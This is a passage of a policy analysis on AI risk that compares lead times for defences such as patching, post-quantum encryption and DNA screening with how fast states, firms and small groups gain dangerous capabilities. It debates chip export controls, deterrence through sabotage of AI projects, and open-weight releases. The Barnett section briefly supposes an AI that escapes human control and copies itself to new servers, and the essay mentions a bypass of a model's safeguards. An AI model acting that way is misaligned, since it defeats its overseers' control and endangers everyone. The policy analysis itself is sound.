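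A single company can evidently switch to post-quantum cryptography in months when it has to. Browser makers can also switch quickly because they control their browsers' updates. By late 2025, about half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a large network company, used a post-quantum method to agree on encryption keys. Cash machines, industrial controls and old government systems don't update automatically, and upgrading them takes up most of the years in the British plan.

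Encryption needs a stricter version of the lead-time test, because a state can record messages today and decrypt them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the point as a simple inequality. If data must stay secret for S years, migration takes L years and the old encryption fails after T years, the data is safe only if

S + L < T

Suppose a ministry needs its messages to stay secret for ten years and needs five years to migrate to new encryption. It has to begin migrating 15 years before anyone can break its current encryption. If that encryption fails in 2030, the ministry should have begun in 2015, and nothing it does now will protect the messages a rival has already stored. Few small groups can record enough traffic to do this, so the threat comes mainly from states.

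Chip controls may do little to lengthen T in this case. Rivals need a capable model to find such a weakness, but once somebody has found a mathematical method, it can spread in a short document. Two companies found their methods separately, as Calif and OpenAI did with PHP, which suggests that others will follow. The number of chips an attack needs depends on the method, which outsiders don't know.

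The new standards could also have weaknesses. In 2022, researchers broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Many organisations therefore use old and new encryption together, so that an attacker has to break both.

### Defences that work against several kinds of actor

Patching helps against everyone who attacks through a known flaw, whether a gang, a careless firm's AI agent or an intelligence service. It protects least against states, which can find or buy flaws that nobody has reported. Masks and outbreak detection also work no matter who released the disease. Securing AI model weights slows all outsiders, though not equally.

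DNA screening works against a much narrower range of actors, because a small group usually has to order DNA from a company, while a state with its own laboratories can make it. Inspections wouldn't easily fill that gap. In a reply to Chan, Michael O'Hanlon notes that biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier, and that governments have never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. Defence against a state's programme has to rely mostly on deterrence and medical preparation.

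Deterrence has the opposite gap because it requires an attacker whom the victim can identify and who has something to lose. Governments have territory and firms have assets, but an anonymous group running a downloaded model may expose neither. Some attackers do reveal themselves through carelessness. Investigators identified the hacker in Uren's example because he had edited his CV on the server he was attacking from, but only after he had broken into at least 14 companies.

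If money is short, governments should begin with measures that protect against several kinds of actor and have short lead times, above all basic network security. But they can't put off slow measures just because they seem less urgent. Replacing encryption will take until 2035, so that work needs funding today, even if a small group is likely to attack sooner.

### Do stronger models shorten the lead times?

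Defenders often get the best models first, as Glasswing's partners did. This can shorten L, but only for the parts of the work that a model can do. If writing a patch takes two weeks (Anthropic's average for serious open-source flaws) and installing it takes 43 days (Verizon's median), a model that wrote the patch instantly would cut the 57-day total by about a quarter. The exact share is uncertain because the two figures come from different kinds of organisation, but installation would still take most of the time.

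Firms that own both the code and the servers gain the most. Anthropic reports that customers of its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks, and that it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Volunteers who receive hundreds of reports about software that other people run gain much less. The PHP Foundation uses AI to sort and check reports, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch. The foundation also scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits later reports from Calif, OpenAI and the security firm Wiz with showing how serious the memory problem was.

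More patches can increase the danger for a while, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, as in GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. If models let developers publish ten times as many fixes while customers install them no faster, attackers get ten times as many hints. Anthropic plans to shorten the time before it discloses serious flaws to 30 days, starting in January 2027. That will put pressure on slow maintainers but may leave some users exposed.

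Vaccines have the same bottleneck. Moderna settled the design of its covid-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome. Nearly all of the following 11 months went on testing, manufacturing and approval, so a better model for designing vaccines would have saved almost no time. A model that helped run trials or factories might save more.

Stronger models therefore shorten lead times most when one organisation controls every step and has prepared to use each new model as it arrives. When defences depend on volunteers, factories, trials or legislation, stronger models have so far mostly moved the delay to a later step.

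The table applies the test to the main combinations of actor and threat. Times run from the first public warning, or from the capability's first appearance if there was no warning. "Strong" means an entry rests on a count or a fixed date, "fair" means it is inferred from several measurements, and "weak" means it rests on a single precedent or illustrative inputs.

| Actor | Threat | Route | Closing time | First defence | Lead time |
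|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | Hacking | Open release | About 5 months (strong, one case) | Basic network security, then patching | Weeks to 2 months for one flaw (fair); years for the open-source backlog (weak) |
| Small group | Biological attack | Open release, plus materials and skill | 4–10 months for advice (weak); unknown for the rest | DNA synthesis screening | 1.5–3 years (weak) |
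| Frontier firm | Careless release or stolen weights | Its own training | None | Secured weights and incident reports | Reports already required (strong); security against states takes years (weak) |
| Following firm | Matching one dangerous capability | Its own training | 1.7–4.2 years (weak) | Capability tests and liability | EU liability from 9 December 2026 (strong); tests 1–2 years (weak) |
| State | Large cyberattack | Its own chips or stolen weights | Under 1 to 2 years (fair) | Deterrence and hardened infrastructure | Deterrence exists; infrastructure 3 years or more (weak) |
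| State | Decrypting recorded messages | New mathematics or a quantum computer | Unknown, possibly months | Post-quantum cryptography | Months for two companies, until 2035 for whole countries (fair, from plans) |
| State | Matching the frontier in total compute | Its own chip industry | At least until 2030 (fair) | Verified limits on compute | A few years after serious work begins (weak) |

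## Must a bridge strategy be judged separately for each kind of actor?

An export ban on chips may keep China behind the frontier into the 2030s without stopping a criminal from downloading a capable model next week. Whether compute controls work therefore depends on the actor, which is a good reason to judge each actor separately. But separate judgement works only if the windows close independently, and often they don't, as when a firm publishes its weights and closes the window for small groups too.

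### Deterrence for states, denial for terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats great powers and terrorists differently because threats work only on great powers. A great power has a lot to lose, so its rivals can influence its decisions. Terrorists and small pariah states, which the paper calls rogue actors, are less predictable, so governments have to keep dangerous capabilities from them.

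For great powers, the paper proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state seems close to building a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by spying on the developers, then secretly spoil training runs, then openly attack data centres with malware and finally bomb them. The paper argues that this threat already exists because a large data centre is hard to protect, and building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual.

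For rogue actors, the paper recommends that governments track chips, secure model weights and put safeguards on publicly available models. It doesn't recommend trying to protect weights from a superpower, because that could take years and would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. Publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival state, because terrorists are much more likely than states to use such weapons. The paper therefore suggests an international ban on releasing models that match expert virologists.

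This kind of deterrence is suited to stopping frontier projects, since they need data centres that satellites can see. It does much less to stop a state from reaching a fixed level of capability, which may eventually be possible at a site too small for its rivals to find.

The argument about rogue actors has a similar gap. Hendrycks and colleagues say that limits on compute greatly restrict these actors, because a model's benchmark scores closely follow the compute used to train it. This argument holds only for groups that train their own models. On a related point, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, objects to comparing chips with uranium because a bomb always needs scarce material, whereas people can copy a trained model indefinitely.

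Critics have also attacked the deterrence half, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers several of them. Iskander Rehman of the research institute RAND and his colleagues argue that a threatened state might as well carry on, since it would lose its AI programme by obeying and would lose nothing more to sabotage. David Abecassis adds that AI systems doing their own research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could react.

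Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections that last stage takes months to years, and that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down. Their reply to Abecassis depends on forecasts that nobody can check yet. Rehman's objection is harder to answer. A country that starts a nuclear war may lose its cities, but a state that is sabotaged would lose only the project it was told to give up, unless its rivals also threatened something else. *Superintelligence Strategy* allows for threats against other assets, though such threats would raise the risk of war.

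The two halves of the strategy also depend on each other. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that deterrence between great powers is worth little if extremists or rogue regimes acquire large stocks of chips. Smuggling chips to a small actor could therefore weaken an arrangement between great powers.

### How long should denial last?

Toner wrote partly in answer to that paper. She agrees that capable models could help terrorists carry out massive attacks and that society isn't ready. But training keeps getting cheaper, so she thinks governments shouldn't try to block the spread of such models indefinitely.

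She accepts chip controls aimed at a frontier target and would keep some of the paper's other tools. For example, she is pessimistic about using security features inside chips to stop terrorists but thinks they might help verify an agreement between the United States and China. She rejects how long the controls would last. She finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a year or two of delay before open releases, which is close to her own view.

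Hendrycks and colleagues want lasting restrictions because they expect attackers to keep the advantage. Owners of power grids and water systems may leave software unpatched for years or even decades, and an engineered virus could spread faster than anyone could develop a cure. If they are right, an adaptation buffer could end with the most important systems still exposed.

This is a good argument for wanting a permanent barrier, but it doesn't make one possible, because training costs keep falling whether or not the defences are ready. The slow pace of infrastructure repairs is better seen as a reason to start early. Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will succeed, and she would not expect it to go well if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval and a risk of losing control of AI systems. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is much less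 confident that society could adapt to machines more capable than itself.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Toner said there had been very little clarity or agreement about the goal of the chip export controls. Judging the controls separately for each actor doesn't fully solve that problem. Each judgement must also specify an aim, because controls on the same state can have more than one. If controls delay China's access to a hacking capability by a year, they have failed if the aim was to deny China that capability, but may be succeeding if the aim was to limit how many copies it can run.

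### One actor's access can become another's

Most small groups will get a dangerous capability because a firm publishes it. So the date the window closes for them depends mostly on when it closes for the firm and how long the firm then waits to publish.

Theft can have the same effect, though less reliably. Even a spy agency that keeps a stolen model secret creates new copies that its staff or contractors could leak. Barnett notes that if weights reach only a few people, the authorities might still stop them from spreading further, but would find it extremely hard to confirm that nobody had made another copy.

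Because small groups depend on firms, a control that slows firms also delays small groups. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, says that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. This is evidence against ChinaTalk's doubt that Chinese firms could train on rented foreign chips at all. It also means that the November 2026 US rule on remote access could slow the firms that publish the best open models.

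Small groups might not face the whole delay. If the rule set Chinese firms back by six months, a small group could switch to American open models. It would then wait only about three months longer, assuming the gap between Chinese and American open models was the same as in early December.

The controls may also push firms to publish their models. Cheung and Wang argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that Beijing supports open weights partly because China is short of compute. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% as much compute as the United States. A tighter export ban strengthens two reasons for a Chinese firm to publish a model. Developers around the world improve it without using the firm's chips, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it.

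It is uncertain how much export controls push Chinese firms to release open models, because firms also have commercial reasons to do so. A product director at Zhipu AI said that Americans wouldn't accept a Chinese company's hosted service, so the company had to be open to enter that market. ByteDance faces the same chip shortage but keeps its Doubao models closed. Export controls are probably one motive among several, but a government that tightens them shouldn't assume the number of open releases will stay the same.

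### Governments can stop their own firms from publishing

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export restrictions or bans on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed one of the proposed limits, 2 trillion parameters (Chan 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Associated Press). Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology.

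*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports the other limits, citing a post by an account linked to Chinese state television. The rules would also restrict models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models ranked in the world's top ten for capability. They wouldn't cover access through a hosted service. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), they would also exempt AI technology already public through open-source release or academic papers.

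These limits would work better for delaying new releases than for holding back a given capability. Two of them are fixed and have the same weakness as the thresholds in American state law. The third depends on ranking in the top ten, and a model that ranks there today will drop out as better ones appear. Unless officials lowered the fixed limits, a firm could eventually publish a model as dangerous as those covered today without meeting any of the three.

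Beijing may not apply the rules strictly. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open-source release within about a week of the proposal. Some Chinese scholars want stricter rules. Cheung and Wang describe a plan by Chen Bing of Nankai University that would let developers release basic models after filing with a regulator. Frontier models would need a security assessment, and models that bear on national security would in principle stay closed.

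A Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, since most people lack the compute to run the best models at a threatening scale. This argument is fair for Kimi K3 but less convincing for Zhipu's own GLM-5.3, which runs on a few gaming graphics cards.

The American government has less power over published weights. Cheung and Wang find that it has no legal tool to control them. A January 2025 rule would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models but not for published weights. The Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect. By its own terms, the later voluntary scheme for government review of new models does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

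If Beijing stopped a firm from publishing a model, the firm and the Chinese state would keep the capability, but small groups would lose their easiest route to it. Although this decision wouldn't restrict chips, it could delay small groups more than any chip ban. Someone who judged how a bridge strategy affects small groups by looking only at compute controls would miss this delay.

### Is a dangerous model dangerous in anyone's hands?

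Barnett's case for early, worldwide prevention leaves little room for judging actors separately. During training, developers keep many copies of a model on different chips and save intermediate versions. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so a developer could also hide a copy. Even an honest government therefore couldn't prove that a dangerous model was gone, and a model trained in any country would threaten every other country.

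There would also be no clear last moment to act, because nobody can say in advance what a new model will be able to do or how many untracked chips are too many. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips and monitoring capabilities now, before they decide whether to restrict development.

The answer depends largely on what counts as dangerous. Barnett includes models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that somebody could modify to do either. These cases differ greatly. An AI that escapes human control and copies itself to new servers would threaten everyone, whoever trained it. Barnett's conclusion follows for a model like that, because one failure anywhere is enough to cause the harm.

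A model that helps a novice make a pathogen is most dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to cause a pandemic. A copy held on a laboratory's secure servers, or by a government that fears retaliation, adds risk mainly because it might leak. Nobody can prove that such a copy has been deleted, which is a reason to guard it and prepare biological defences, but this doesn't by itself show that the only option was to prevent the model from existing.

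The danger from a model that can automate AI research also depends on how many chips its owner has. A state could run thousands of copies and test their ideas, while a small group could run one and test very little. Barnett acknowledges that if dangerous use takes a lot of compute, it may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. That protection would weaken as models needed less compute to run. If a dangerous use needed 10,000 chips at first and the requirement fell as fast as the price of AI performance, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, it would need only 100 to 400 chips two years later.

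The definition is hard to apply if it includes models that somebody could modify. Some published models may already meet it, which would mean that prevention has failed for them without anyone noticing. Barnett's answer is to act conservatively, which is reasonable as long as the early steps impose little burden. Tracking chips is a small burden compared with banning research. Justifying a ban would require much better evidence that the models in question would be dangerous whoever held them.

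### Should resilience come first?

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They set a high bar for what they call extraordinary interventions. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

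Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip export controls as a modest intervention that reasonable people can disagree about. But they object to relying on them to keep a capability from spreading when open models are only months behind. To make that work, governments would have to license model releases and restrict open weights, and might end up controlling where researchers can travel. They compare this with the American attempt to restrict encryption software, which would have held back online banking and shopping. Courts and later governments undid those restrictions. Uren more bluntly calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

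Such an intervention can cut off users it doesn't target. On 12 June 2026, after Amazon told the White House about a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos that applied to all foreign nationals. Complying was so complicated that Anthropic withdrew both products entirely, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on future releases.

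Those 18 days were about an eighth of the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Defenders who relied on the withdrawn models presumably lost that time, but attackers who used open models did not.

The best reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that a government that gives up on delay may get neither delay nor resilience. Resilience requires laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they admit that the US government is bad at providing these. Holding back a model takes only one company, and they accept that a short delay can help defenders, as it did under Project Glasswing.

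They also argue that society has absorbed superhuman tools for finding software flaws before. Fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until it crashes, have been freely available for years, and defenders benefited most. The comparison is weaker for the newest models, because an expert has to turn the crash a fuzzer finds into an attack, whereas GLM-5.3 can build the exploit on its own.

But time alone doesn't produce defences. The American government had an early warning about biological threats and still let its DNA screening rule stall. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that a government relying on nonproliferation will neglect resilience, and that a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper will then do more damage. The stalled rule supports their concern about neglect, but it doesn't show that the government would have acted faster if the delay had been shorter.

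R Street Institute's *Model Panic* suggests asking whether a restriction on one provider controls the capability itself or only who can get it easily. The answer depends on the actor. A state can hire experts and find another route, so the restriction mostly inconveniences it. For a novice, such as the hacker in Uren's example, the need for expertise is much of the barrier.

The sceptics' figure of a few months also applies only to fixed capabilities, so it does little to weaken the case for controls that target the frontier.

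Some critics of chip controls want to add other kinds of control. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get round any single barrier, and proposes limits on training compute, on the use of finished models and on cloud access. A firm or a state would find all three harder to get past than one. But a small group that runs downloaded weights on its own gaming cards avoids the limits on use and cloud access, and the limit on training compute helps only if it stopped a firm from training the model.

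### Two rules for the same control

People who agreed on the closing times could still disagree about whether the strategy had worked. Under a strict rule, the strategy fails if any actor gains a dangerous capability before the defence against it is ready. Another rule is to add up the expected harm from all actors and approve a control if the harm it prevents outweighs its drawbacks.

Suppose a government can cut the supply of chips so that every actor needs 12 more months to train a model. The numbers in this example are invented. Times are in months from the first warning, harm is in arbitrary units, and the control's downsides equal 30 units. Each actor causes harm only from the month it gains access until the month the defence is ready. The firm causes harm through carelessness, while the others cause it on purpose.

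| Actor | Threat | Access without / with control | Defence ready | Harm per month | Total harm without / with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Hacking | 12 / 24 | 20 | 2 | 16 / 0 |
| State | Biological | 12 / 24 | 10 | 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Firm | Hacking | 18 / 30 | 20 | 1 | 2 / 0 |
| Firm | Biological | 18 / 30 | 24 | 1 | 6 / 0 |
| Small group | Hacking | 60 / 72 | 24 | 3 | 0 / 0 |
| Small group | Biological | 60 / 72 | 36 | 10 | 0 / 0 |

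With the control, every defence is ready in time, so the control passes the strict rule. It fails the sum rule because it costs 30 units and prevents only 24 units of harm.

Now suppose that the firm publishes its weights as soon as it has the capability. The small group no longer has to train anything, and its rows change:

| Actor | Threat | Access without / with control | Defence ready | Harm per month | Total harm without / with control |
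|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | Hacking | 18 / 30 | 24 | 3 | 18 / 0 |
| Small group | Biological | 18 / 30 | 36 | 10 | 180 / 60 |

Both verdicts reverse. The control fails under the strict rule because the small group can attempt a biological attack six months before the defence is ready. It passes under the sum rule because the total is 222 units without the control and 90 with it (60 units of harm plus the control's cost of 30). The link increases the danger, but it also makes the control more valuable because slowing the firm now slows the small group too.

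The strict rule is a poor guide to whether the control is worth having here, because rejecting the control would add 132 units of harm and cost. But the rule does help identify the late defence, which can't be seen from the total. If the government could also have the biological defence ready seven months sooner, in month 29, the control would pass both rules. The useful procedure is therefore to calculate the closing times together, with the links included, and then check each actor and threat separately.

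A control can also cause one actor to give another access. Suppose the firm publishes its model only because the chip shortage makes it want outside help. Without the control, total harm is 24 units, as in the first table. With it, the small group gains access in month 30, and harm and cost together come to 90 units. The control fails under both rules, although it delays every actor's own training as much as before.

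The sum rule needs estimates of harm that nobody has, and the result here depends heavily on the figure of 10 units a month for a biological attack by a small group. At 1 unit a month, the control would still come out ahead, but by 24 units rather than 132. If one outcome were human extinction, it would outweigh everything else in the sum, and a single failure would matter almost as much as it does under the strict rule. Even then, if a control halved the chance of extinction without removing it, the strict rule would count the control as a failure, while the sum rule would favor it despite almost any drawback.
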